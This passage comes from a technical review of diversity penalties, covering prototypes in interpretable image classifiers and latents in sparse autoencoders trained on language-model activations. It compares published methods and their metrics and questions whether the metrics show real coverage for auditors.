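Prototypes can avoid collapse and still not end up in useful places. Cirrincione tested the distance loss with a fixed image encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and found that it grouped 26.5 percent of the images correctly. Standard k-means, which repeatedly moves each cluster centre to the average of its nearest points, grouped 64.4 percent correctly.

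### Pressure from the classification task

Training a classifier can remove the differences that would keep its prototypes apart. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to neural collapse, in which the representations within a class converge on the class average late in training. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, encourages this convergence because tighter classes are easier to separate. If a bird's wing, beak and tail have nearly the same representation, every prototype for that species ends up near it. In the clustering example, this would correspond to a shrinking variance, which lowers the temperature needed to keep the prototypes apart.

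Jia and colleagues argue that the classification loss eventually outweighs any diversity penalty. They therefore require the prototypes of each class to remain perpendicular unit vectors throughout training, so no two of them can coincide.

Perpendicular prototypes point in different directions, but those directions need not match different parts of the bird. The method scores an image region by adding up its squared similarities to the class's prototypes. For a region with representation (3, 4), the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 9 + 16 = 25. The rotated pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives 25 + 0, so a pair that matches recognisable parts scores no higher than a rotated pair that does not. Jia and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by giving each prototype its own weight and by rewarding prototypes that respond to small, separate areas of the image. The complete method improved accuracy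 and causal faithfulness, the extent to which the highlighted evidence drives the decision. But it combines several changes, so these gains do not isolate the effect of perpendicular prototypes.

### Partial collapse in self-supervised models

Some image models learn from unlabelled pictures using thousands of prototypes. A "student" network and a "teacher" network receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match its crop to the same prototypes as the teacher does. These prototypes are training targets, and people do not normally read them as explanations. Several developers have published their prototypes, which allowed Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues to count the duplicates for *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025).

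They used an existing definition of partial prototype collapse. Under this definition, prototypes belong to the same group if each has a cosine similarity above 0.975 with the group's representative, an angle of less than about 13 degrees. The number of unique prototypes is the number of groups.

| Model | Prototypes at the start | Unique after training |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 (1.5%) |
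| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 (10.8%) |
| iBOT | 8,192 | 3,057 (37.3%) |
| iBOT variant with a diversity penalty | 8,192 | 7,895 (96.4%) |
| DINOv2 | 262,144 | 112,757 (43.0%) |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 (99.9%) |

Even within one model, the training task affects how many prototypes collapse. DINOv2 has separate prototypes for whole images and for small patches. Only about 2 percent of the whole-image prototypes were unique, compared with 84 percent of the patch prototypes.

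The penalty in the iBOT variant rewards distance between each prototype and its nearest neighbour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KP}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\min_{i\neq k}\lVert c_k-c_i\rVert$$

Both this penalty and the ProSeNet penalty worked, which is evidence against the claim that such penalties must eventually fail. The ProSeNet result is more direct evidence because ProSeNet uses the same classification loss that Jia and colleagues blame, while iBOT trains without class labels.

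Arteaga and colleagues trace partial collapse to training the encoder and the prototypes on the same loss. The prototypes can then lower the loss by becoming alike, without the encoder learning anything more about the images. In models with no safeguard, two-thirds of the prototypes had already collapsed after ten passes through the data. CAPI, which had almost no duplicates, trains its teacher's prototypes on a separate loss.

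To prevent this, they separate the two objectives completely. They treat the prototypes as the centres of a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and update them to fit the encoder's current output. The encoder then trains against these prototypes but cannot move them. When they applied this to CARP, every prototype stayed unique, even when they counted any two less than 60 degrees apart as duplicates. Under the same rule, only about 38 percent of CAPI's prototypes were unique.

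More unique prototypes did not always produce a better model. Arteaga and colleagues trained DINO and CARP on iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 classes of very unequal size, and measured classification accuracy:

| Model | Original | With the nearest-neighbour penalty | With separate objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.3% | 49.0% | 36.2% |
| CARP | 45.9% | 45.3% | 48.9% |

In classes with 20 or fewer training images, separate objectives raised CARP's accuracy from 42.5 to 45.9 percent but lowered DINO's from 41.9 to 33.1 percent. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the drop to DINO's sensitivity to excessive diversity, which required extensive tuning even on the more balanced ImageNet photographs. CARP's average accuracy on eight other datasets barely changed, from 79.06 to 79.18 percent with a common type of encoder. Keeping prototypes distinct can help rare classes, but the number of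 unique prototypes does not predict whether it will.

### Pantypes and the volume loss

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, used an orthonormality loss to prevent collapse. ProtoVAE converts each image into a vector, compares it with several prototypes per class, and has a decoder that can draw the prototypes as pictures. Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, kept the rest of the design but replaced this loss with one based on a DPP. The two losses are

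$$\mathcal{L}_{orth}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert\bar\Phi_k^{\top}\bar\Phi_k-I\big\rVert_F^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{vol}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(\Phi_k^{\top}\Phi_k)}}$$

The columns of Φₖ are the prototypes of class *k*, and the bar means that ProtoVAE first subtracts their average. The square root of the determinant is the volume of the box whose edges are the prototypes.

ProtoVAE subtracts the average from each class's prototypes, so they sum to zero and cannot all be perpendicular. Its orthonormality loss is lowest when every pair is exactly √2 apart, whether the class's images are nearly identical or vary widely. This fixed target helps explain why Kjærsgaard and colleagues found that multiplying the loss by 100 hardly changed the variety of the prototypes.

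The volume loss has no such limit. Two perpendicular prototypes of length 1 have a volume of 1 and a loss of 1. Tripling both lengths raises the volume to 9 and lowers the loss to 0.11. The loss therefore falls as prototypes move away from the origin, not only as the angles between them widen, so the rest of the training objective has to keep them near the data.

Kjærsgaard and colleagues trained both versions on four image datasets, and their accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The volume loss produced visibly more varied prototypes. For example, the prototypes for the digit 1 included left-leaning strokes, right-leaning strokes and a 1 with a horizontal base.

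To estimate coverage, Kjærsgaard and colleagues took the "bag" class from a set of clothing pictures, found the 100 images closest to each of its five prototypes, and drew the smallest convex outline, or hull, around those images. With the volume loss, this hull covered 77 percent of the hull of the whole class, compared with 33 percent for ProtoVAE. But they measured this in a two-dimensional UMAP projection of a 256-dimensional space, and UMAP does not preserve areas. A hull can also be large when images lie only around its edge, so the result shows greater spread but not that the prototypes represent everything inside.

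A stronger result came from UTK Face, a set of about 20,000 face photographs labelled by sex and race. White men make up 23 percent of the people in it and Black women 9 percent. Kjærsgaard and colleagues report these averages over three runs:

| Measure | ProtoVAE | Volume loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 95.08% | 95.42% |
| Accuracy, White men | 96.35% | 95.21% |
| Accuracy, Black women | 91.67% | 94.90% |
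| Gap between the two groups | 4.69 points | 0.32 points |
| Racial diversity of the prototypes (entropy) | 1.26 | 1.43 |

The gap narrowed mostly because accuracy improved for Black women, which accounted for about three-quarters of the change. The rest came from worse accuracy for White men. The prototypes also represented a wider mix of races, judging by the test photograph nearest to each one. This suggests spreading prototypes out can help a group with few examples. However, the table compares only two groups, and changing the loss also changed the encoder, so the gain may not come entirely from the prototypes' positions.

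### Prototypes that represent nothing

A strong volume loss can push a prototype away from all the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues use this to choose the number of prototypes. They start with more prototypes than a class needs, then remove any that is not the closest one to at least one training image. On handwritten digits, this rule removed a prototype for 9, a digit that varied less than the others. *ProtoryNet* (2020) describes a similar problem in text classifiers, where prototypes can end up too far from any sentence to represent it.

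In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) regard prototypes as a fault if they remain in the finished model but the classifier never uses them as its closest match. They call these prototypes "ghosted" because a reader still sees them. About 61 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes for handwritten digits and about 70 percent of those for celebrity faces were ghosted.

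Ghosted prototypes can make a dictionary look diverse. Gautam and colleagues score diversity from 0, when every prototype is distinct, to 1, when all are equally similar. ProtoVAE scored an excellent 0.014 on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, even though 64 percent of its prototypes were ghosted. A geometric score therefore needs a check that each prototype represents some real data.

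As an alternative, Gautam and colleagues ran k-means on each class's representations and used the cluster centres as prototypes. This left no ghosted prototypes on any of the seven datasets. They also counted how many of 40 labelled attributes appeared in the celebrity photographs nearest to the prototypes. ProtoPNet reached 32 attributes with 12 prototypes and then stopped gaining. With k-means centres in the same representation space, the number kept rising as they added prototypes, so coverage improved even though the diversity score was almost unchanged (0.717 against 0.715). The test is generous, because a prototype whose nearest photograph shows a hat need not represent hats.

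### Geometric and combinatorial diversity

A set can be varied in appearance without being varied in the way that matters to an auditor. Kjærsgaard and colleagues draw on a distinction by Celis and colleagues (2016) between geometric diversity, the volume that a set of vectors spans, and combinatorial diversity, the entropy of the groups it contains:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of the set that belongs to group *i*. The entropy is zero if everyone belongs to one group and highest if all groups are equally common.

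The two measures can rank the same choices differently. Suppose a photograph's vector has one pair of numbers for background and another for skin tone, with background given three times the weight. A light-skinned person on a beach is (3, 0, 1, 0), a light-skinned person in an office is (0, 3, 1, 0), and a dark-skinned person on a beach is (3, 0, 0, 1). The cosine is 0.1 between the two light-skinned people and 0.9 between the two people on the beach. The determinant of the cosine matrix is therefore higher for the two light-skinned people (0.99 against 0.19), but their skin-tone entropy is lower (0 against 0.69).

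Kjærsgaard and colleagues warn that their volume loss rewards only geometric diversity, so background or pose can dominate if it varies more than skin tone. They used cropped and aligned faces to reduce this variation, so the gain for Black women may not carry over to ordinary photographs. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would also not know which variation to remove.

### Measuring spread and coverage separately

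Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, compared coverage and diversity using bird photographs with 15 labelled body parts. Their coverage score combines the share of prototypes that fall on a labelled part with the share of parts that at least one prototype captures. Their diversity score falls when prototypes overlap on the same part or concentrate on a few parts.

They also designed a classifier called DAPL, which pairs each prototype of a class with its own attention head. Each head learns its own way of relating different regions of the image. A contrastive term makes the prototypes more distinct, and an optional foreground term discourages them from responding to the background.

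| Classifier | Diversity score | Coverage score | Birds identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| DAPL with foreground term | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |

PixPNet had the highest diversity and the lowest coverage. Lin and Wright's diversity measure may contribute to this, because it can count prototypes as overlapping only if they are on the same labelled part. ProtoPShare, which shares prototypes between classes, had nearly the best coverage despite low diversity. Adding the foreground term to DAPL raised diversity by 0.150 but coverage by only 0.007. In a separate experiment, however, strengthening that term raised coverage from 0.446 to 0.596. The contrastive term worked best at a moderate strength, and setting it too high reduced both coverage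 and accuracy.

Coverage of body parts also doesn't quite measure what an auditor needs. If a classifier identifies seabirds partly by the water behind them, a prototype for water would expose that shortcut, but this score would count the prototype as a mistake.

A training objective can also reward coverage directly. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, start with a list *A* of named concepts, or anchors, and measure how far each one is from the nearest neuron:

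$$d_{anchor}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_j\lVert u_j-f(a)\rVert$$

Here *f*(*a*) is a text model's vector for the anchor's name, and *uⱼ* describes neuron *j* in the same space. A second neuron for the same anchor does not improve the score unless it is a closer match. The distance was 0.38 for a well-trained image classifier and 0.47 for a badly trained one with 3 percent accuracy. Khan and colleagues report that adding this distance to the training loss improved accuracy, interpretability and the variety of concepts. However, concepts missing from the list do not improve the score. The method also changes the model, so it is better suited to building a model than to auditing an existing one.

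### Choosing named concepts

Concept bottleneck models need a list of named concepts before training. Language models can generate far more concepts than a person could review, so researchers select a subset that is relevant but not repetitive.

LaBo (Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a submodular objective, in which a concept adds less value if the list already contains similar ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) implements LaBo's approach and four others. One of these is random choice, the baseline a method has to beat to show that diversity helps. The paper calls another "orthogonality selection" and describes it as choosing maximally different concepts, but the method uses facility location. As the earlier noise-latent example showed, facility location favours concepts that represent the candidates well over concepts that are merely unlike one another.

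*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts one at a time by how much each reveals about the correct class, minus how much it overlaps with those already chosen. It measures both as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. "Has red breast" and "has red chest" both help identify a robin, but after choosing one, the method ranks the other low.

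This measure can also treat different concepts as duplicates if they usually occur together. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* gives "has wings" and "flight capable" as an example of overlap. Treating them as duplicates is reasonable for most birds, but an auditor who wants to know how a classifier handles penguins needs both. The overlap depends on the data used for the ranking, so the two would look interchangeable in a dataset with few flightless birds.

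The method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) needs no class labels. It repeatedly adds the concept that most improves a reconstruction of the images' representations, and skips any concept that is an exact linear combination of those already chosen. This can exclude combinations that pairwise comparisons miss, but near-copies can get through because they are still linearly independent. Because it selects by reconstruction error, the method also tends to favour common patterns over rare ones, as SAEs do.

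*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) generates many concepts that could explain the data and lets a human expert choose from a small, varied selection. Once the expert picks one, it proposes others that work well with it. Its test data has six clusters of points and 15 possible boundaries between them, so different sets of concepts can separate the clusters. Accuracy alone may therefore not identify the most meaningful set. Variety gives the expert more distinct options, and an odd or meaningless suggestion does little harm because the expert can reject it.

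## What have diversity penalties done to sparse autoencoders?

Researchers who penalize an SAE's latents for being similar have to judge the penalty by its effect on the dictionary. They cannot check it against classification accuracy, as they can with prototypes, because an SAE does not classify anything. Several of the scores they use measure almost the same thing as the penalty, so an improvement in those scores shows little more than that the training worked.

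### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added an orthogonality penalty to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step they divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192. A latent's penalty is the squared cosine between its decoder direction and the most similar direction in its chunk:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j\in C(i),\;j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

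Here *m* is the number of latents and *C*(*i*) is the chunk containing latent *i*. Searching within chunks keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of latents. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has eight chunks, so two near-copies are in the same chunk about once in eight steps.

Every copied latent scores 1 under this penalty, so a dictionary full of copies cannot minimise it, although such a dictionary can minimise a sum of squared cosines over all pairs. But like other squared-cosine penalties, this one hardly pushes near-copies apart. It pushes hardest at a cosine of 0.71, the cosine between the "short" latent and the general latent in the earlier absorption example. The penalty therefore seems better suited to preventing absorption than copying.

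Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens of web text. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65 percent lower than for BatchTopK and composition was 15 percent lower, while explained variance fell slightly. They then repeated the comparison on layer 20:

| SAE | Explained variance | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
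| Standard L1 | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

The nearest-neighbour cosine is the quantity that OrtSAE penalises, measured over the whole dictionary. Calculated the same way as the earlier baselines, it would be about 0.09 for random directions.

The composition score also measures something close to what the penalty optimizes. It is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains, so a low score means the meta-SAE could not break the latents down well. Nearly perpendicular directions share little that a meta-SAE could reuse, so they tend to score low whether or not they represent anything.

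Absorption is a better test because it depends on when latents fire. But the test misses cases where several latents absorb a concept together, so spreading a letter's direction over more latents could lower the absorption count without making the general latent fire.

Korznikov and colleagues based their claim of "9% more distinct features" on a comparison between an OrtSAE and a BatchTopK SAE. They called a latent distinct if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. By that rule, 9 percent of OrtSAE's latents (about 5,900) were distinct, against 1.5 percent of BatchTopK's (about 980). A random direction would easily count as distinct, since its closest match among 65,536 latents would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Dead latents might count too, if they stayed near their random starting points. In a later replication by another group, 4.61 percent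 of OrtSAE's latents were dead, against 0.06 percent of BatchTopK's. If the original run had a similar share, dead latents could make up about half of the 9 percent.

Some of the new latents look useful. One BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen". Korznikov and colleagues could rebuild its direction from two OrtSAE latents, one for that word and one for royal titles in general. An auditor searching for royalty would find the general latent more easily.

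OrtSAE matched BatchTopK on most of the other tests: explanation accuracy, causal editing and detection of labelled concepts such as sentiment. Concept detection is the closest of these to audit coverage. If the penalty had freed latents for labelled concepts that BatchTopK missed, detection accuracy should have risen. But the labelled concepts are common, and BatchTopK probably represents them already, so OrtSAE could still help with rare ones. OrtSAE improved spurious correlation removal by 6 percent and targeted probe perturbation by less, but Chanin checked both tests and found them too unreliable for comparing SAEs.

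Computing the penalty at every fifth step added little training time, raising it from 325 to 361 minutes. Using 64 smaller chunks cut this to 340 minutes, but near-copies were then compared less often, and the mean nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20.

### Penalising every pair

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, wanted latents that can be changed one at a time. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.3, steering along one with strength 10 also changes the reading along the other by 3. Their theorem bounds the average mismatch between the intended and the actual effect on the model's output. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention grows with

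$$\delta^2\,(n-1)\,\mu(D),\qquad \mu(D)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}(d_j^{\top}d_k)^2$$

where δ is the strength of the intervention, *n* is the number of latents and μ is their average squared cosine.

The penalty is the sum of squared dot products over all pairs in a random sample of 1,024 latents. On average, this sum is a fixed fraction of the sum over the whole dictionary, so a dictionary full of duplicate latents can still reach the minimum.

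The penalty also has little room to lower the bound, because random directions already come within about 4 percent of the minimum in an SAE of this size. At best, it lowers a clustered dictionary's bound to roughly that of a random one. This may still help, because many tiny overlaps probably matter less than a few large ones, especially in a TopK SAE, which discards small readings.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned four SAEs on mathematical text with different penalty strengths, one of them zero. They then froze each decoder, inserted the SAE into Gemma-2-2B, and fine-tuned the language model around it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the four. The orthogonality loss fell, but this is again just the quantity being penalised. They also ran a behavioural test, replacing first names with latents for other concepts and checking whether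 the model still solved the problem. When they replaced "Mike" with a latent for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages a year.

They report that a stronger penalty made such interventions more isolated. But the language model was also retrained around the dictionary, so an audit of the retrained model may not apply to the original.

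### Merging latents instead of separating them

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that decoder directions are only an indirect handle on absorption, which is a matter of when latents fire. Cross-sample consistency regularisation (C2R) therefore looks at a latent's activity over a whole batch of inputs. For latent *i* and its nearest neighbour *j*, the penalty is

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

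where *Zᵢ* lists the strengths of latent *i* across the batch and ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose 100 words in a batch start with S, and ten of them are the word "short". In the ideal dictionary, a general "starts with S" latent fires at strength 1 on all 100, and a perpendicular "short" latent fires at strength 1 on the ten. If the "short" latent absorbs the general one, it fires at strength 1.41 on those ten, and the general latent fires only on the other 90.

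| | Ideal | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before weighting | 110 | 104.1 |
| Sum of batch norms | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| C2R (multiplied by ρ²) | 0 | 7.0 |

The L1 penalty is lower for absorption than for the ideal dictionary, whereas the sum of the batch norms is higher. But the ideal dictionary does not minimise the batch norms alone. Their sum is lowest, at 13.0, when a quarter of the general latent's strength on the ten shared words moves to the "short" latent. This is why Jin and colleagues' guarantee against absorption holds only above a certain level of leakage, a condition that 88.1 percent of the absorbed pairs in their SAE met. In this two-latent case the factor ρ² removes the problem, because it makes the penalty zero for a perpendicular pair. C2R therefore still relies on the same cosine that OrtSAE penalises.

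C2R penalizes pairs of very active latents most heavily and rare or newly formed ones only lightly, whereas OrtSAE treats all latents alike. The lighter penalty may explain why only 0.90 percent of C2R's latents were dead, but it also means that C2R does less to separate duplicates of a rare concept.

Jin and colleagues trained each type of SAE from five seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 100. The KL score compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change.

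| SAE | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption (95% interval) | Latents per letter | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.960 |

A rival group reproduced more than half of the reduction in absorption across several seeds, which is good evidence that OrtSAE reduces absorption. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the intervals overlap.

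The reductions in splitting are tiny. Across 26 letters, an average of 1.10 latents per letter means 28 or 29 latents, and C2R's average means 27. Jin and colleagues also report a composition score, but this is the average nearest-neighbour cosine similarity, which C2R penalises directly. On layer 20 C2R reached 0.078, below the level expected of random directions, so a lower value is hardly evidence that the latents are more meaningful.

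A dictionary can have low absorption even when its directions overlap heavily. In an ablation of C2R, Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours. Absorption fell to 0.026, less than for any dictionary in the table, but the directions overlapped far more, with a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.57. The KL score also fell, to 0.944.

### Nested dictionaries

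Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in both comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, even though they contain no term that pushes latents apart. Their training loss scores the reconstruction from the first group of latents separately. Take "short" as (1, 1) again, and suppose the first group has a general latent along (1, 0) but no latent for the word itself. If the general latent does not fire, the first group reconstructs (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it fires at strength 1, the error is 1. Training therefore favors firing the general latent, even though a more specific latent becomes available in a later group.

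The mean nearest-neighbour cosine similarity also fell, from 0.354 to 0.148 on layer 20 in Korznikov and colleagues' runs. The Matryoshka loss has no cosine term, so this fall is better evidence of less overlap than the larger fall in OrtSAE.

These figures come from researchers promoting competing methods, who had little reason to tune Matryoshka well, so its lead on absorption is more credible, but its drawbacks may be overstated. Matryoshka explained less variance than BatchTopK (0.811 against 0.843 on Gemma, and 0.722 against 0.769 on Llama-3-8B) and took 15 percent longer to train. On Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had an absorption rate of only 0.007, C2R did slightly better than Matryoshka.

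An auditor mainly concerned about gaps in general latents would probably do better with Matryoshka than with a diversity penalty, though Matryoshka's small first group is prone to hedging. Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested whether their penalties recover more known features. Even for Matryoshka, the two sets of synthetic results described earlier conflict.

### Penalising latents that others can rebuild

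Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, targets latents like the earlier "red square", which pairwise penalties can overlook. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, which pays a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

$$p_i=\exp\big(-\lVert d_i-\hat{d}_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

With σ² = 1, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.90 and a squared error of 1 gives 0.37. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. One weakness is that the formula doesn't distinguish a mixture from a simple shared concept. If the meta-SAE has a latent for "red", then the main SAE's own "red" latent is easy to rebuild and gets the full penalty.

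Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large and tried nine combinations of penalty strength and σ². The main measure was the mean absolute value of φ, the correlation between two latents' on-off firing patterns, over about 209 million pairs. φ is less directly tied to the penalty than a cosine would be, because it depends on when latents fire. The best setting lowered mean absolute φ by 7.5 percent but raised squared reconstruction error by 9.3 percent. All three settings with the strongest penalty raised both measures, φ by 2.6 to 3.8 percent and the error by 13 to 20 percent.

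The 7.5 percent reduction may be an overestimate. The baseline SAE had a mean |φ| of 0.00227 and the best jointly trained one had about 0.00210. But Levinson also trained four independent baseline SAEs, which averaged about 0.00215. The reduction against those is only about 2 percent, though they may have differed from the main baseline in some other way.

An explanation test gives more independent support. A language model read a description of each latent and tried to tell a real example from an altered one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 with joint training. The difference is statistically clear over 20,456 matched pairs, but the jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6 percent of them.

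The individual cases are mixed too. In a smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B, the baseline had one latent for "flash" in general, and joint training produced a separate one for Adobe Flash that scored 0.725. An auditor would hope for this kind of separate latent for a rare sense. For "cookies", the new dictionary separated food from web tracking but used two latents for web tracking. On GPT-2, a latent for "too" (0.727) was replaced by one for "excessively" (0.681) and one for "also" (0.174). The division makes sense, but a reader would find the "also" latent harder to identify from its description.

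### Decorrelating the firing patterns

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, drops the decoder and the reconstruction loss altogether. What remains is an encoder whose outputs *dⱼ* measure how badly each unit matches the input, so zero is a perfect match. The loss is

$$-\log\sum_j e^{-d_j}-\sum_j\log\mathrm{Var}(d_j)+\lVert\mathrm{Corr}(d)-I\rVert_F^2$$

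The first term rewards having at least one matching unit, the second keeps each unit's output varying across inputs, and the third penalises correlations between units.

The last two terms stand in for the log-determinant of the outputs' covariance matrix, which equals the sum of the log-variances plus the log-determinant of the correlation matrix. For small correlations, the second part is about −½ times the squared penalty in the formula. This model is therefore closer to a determinantal objective than the other methods here, although it compares outputs instead of directions.

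Oursland trained it with 64 units on the MNIST handwritten digits. With only the first term of the loss, all 64 units died. Adding the variance term revived them but left a redundancy score of 1,875, and adding the decorrelation term cut this to 29. That drop was expected, because the decorrelation term is the redundancy score itself. Averaged over the 4,032 ordered pairs of units, the two scores correspond to typical correlations of about 0.68 without the decorrelation term and 0.08 with it.

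A classifier that read the 64 outputs identified 93.4 percent of the digits, compared with 90.3 percent for an ordinary SAE. This comparison is not very demanding, since a classifier that reads the raw pixels reaches about 92 percent. It also tests the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelation. Results from 64 units are weak evidence about a language-model dictionary with a thousand times as many units, far more than its number of dimensions.

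### Variety without a similarity penalty

Pan and colleagues found that only about 85 percent of the latents in standard TopK SAEs were unique. For example, two latents both had the explanation "words ending in 'ing'". They randomly set parts of each activation to zero and trained the SAE to reconstruct the original, rather than penalising similarity.

They tested this on two small language models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and report higher coverage, volume and effective rank with no loss in explanation quality. The training loss includes none of these measures, so it does not guarantee the gains. But the gains may be small. Effective rank stayed between about 78 and 84 with or without the noise. Coverage of a reference bank stayed at or below about a quarter, and nobody can verify that the bank contains the features an auditor needs. The volume score is the log-determinant of the explanations'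 text vectors, so it increases with varied wording as well as varied concepts.

Redundancy has a different cause in mixture-of-experts SAEs, which save computation by dividing the dictionary among small "expert" SAEs and sending each activation to one of them. An expert cannot use another expert's latents, so a concept that occurs in many kinds of text may need a copy in several experts. *Beyond Redundancy* reports that experts in the existing design often learned the same latents. These copies rarely fire together, so measures based on when latents fire can make the dictionary look more varied than it is.

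To reduce redundancy, *Beyond Redundancy* sends each activation to at least two experts and keeps the strongest of their combined latents. It also uses feature scaling, which splits each encoder vector into the expert's average vector and a deviation from it, then enlarges the deviation by a learned factor. For example, the vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Doubling their deviations gives (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), which lowers the similarity to 0.72.

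On GPT-2 at an L0 of 16, feature scaling more than halved the share of latents that had a neighbour with similarity above 0.9. The complete method reduced redundancy by 99 percent and reconstruction error by 24 percent compared with earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. But the study matched ordinary SAEs to the new design by computation, so they had only 768 latents, while the new design had 24,576. The results therefore show how to fix a fault in mixture-of-experts SAEs, but they don't establish that the fixed version is less redundant than an ordinary SAE of the same size.

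### Has anyone trained an SAE with a DPP?

No published SAE appears to have been trained with an actual DPP likelihood. Pan and colleagues use a log-determinant only to measure the result, and Oursland's penalties only approximate one.

Methods that encourage both diversity and sparsity predate SAEs for language models. *Diversity in Machine Learning* (2018) surveys methods that add a log-determinant to the training objective to keep learned factors apart, including one that combines a related term with an L1 penalty. In *Diversifying Sparsity Using Variational Determinantal Point Processes*, Batmanghelich, Quon and colleagues (2014) used a DPP in sparse regression, which predicts an outcome from a few of many possible inputs. They selected genes whose activity predicts a tumour's type, and their selections were more diverse than those of standard sparse methods, with no loss of accuracy.

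An SAE could use a DPP in a similar way by treating the latents that fire on each token as a sample from the DPP. The computation would be manageable. With about 70 active latents, the determinant takes roughly 100,000 operations per token. If the kernel uses dot products, the normalising constant is the same for every token, so it only has to be computed once per training step. The active latents also need not overlap, since 2,304 dimensions have room for 70 orthogonal directions.

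Such a likelihood would discourage similar latents from firing together, but it would do little to prevent copies that fire on different tokens. It might even encourage absorption. When the general latent at (1, 0) and the "short" latent at (0.71, 0.71) both fire, their determinant is 0.5, and when only one fires it is 1. Training could raise the determinant by making the two directions perpendicular, as an auditor would want, or by stopping the general latent from firing when the "short" latent does.

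## How can a diversity objective misrepresent what the model uses?

Penalizing similar latents makes sense if the model represents different concepts with very different directions. But if two of the model's features point in similar directions, accurate latents for them are also similar, and the penalty pulls those latents away from the features. The dictionary then looks more varied but describes the model less accurately.

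### When the model's own features are similar

Suppose two features are 60 degrees apart and never occur on the same token. The common one occurs on 10 percent of tokens and the rare one on 1 percent, always at strength 1. Each has one latent, which fires on the right tokens at the best strength for its direction. If training turns a latent away from its feature by an angle *s*, the squared error on that feature is sin²(*s*). Add a penalty of 0.005 times the squared cosine between the latents. If *a* is the turn of the common latent and *b* the turn of the rare one, the total loss is

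$$0.1\sin^2 a+0.01\sin^2 b+0.005\cos^2(60^\circ+a+b)$$

At the minimum, turning either latent slightly further costs as much in reconstruction as it saves in penalty, which gives

$$0.1\sin 2a=0.01\sin 2b=0.005\sin 2(60^\circ+a+b)$$

In the solution, the common latent turns by about 0.9 degrees and the rare one by about 9.3 degrees. The rare latent turns about ten times as far because the objective penalizes errors on its feature a tenth as much.

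This would barely affect the usual scores. The latents still reconstruct 99.7 percent of what the two features contribute, and the matching score (MCC) that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use would be 0.993. The rare latent has a cosine of 0.99 with its feature, so an auditor would still find it. With a very strong penalty, the latents become almost perpendicular, and the rare one turns by nearly 28 degrees, which lowers its cosine with its feature to 0.89.

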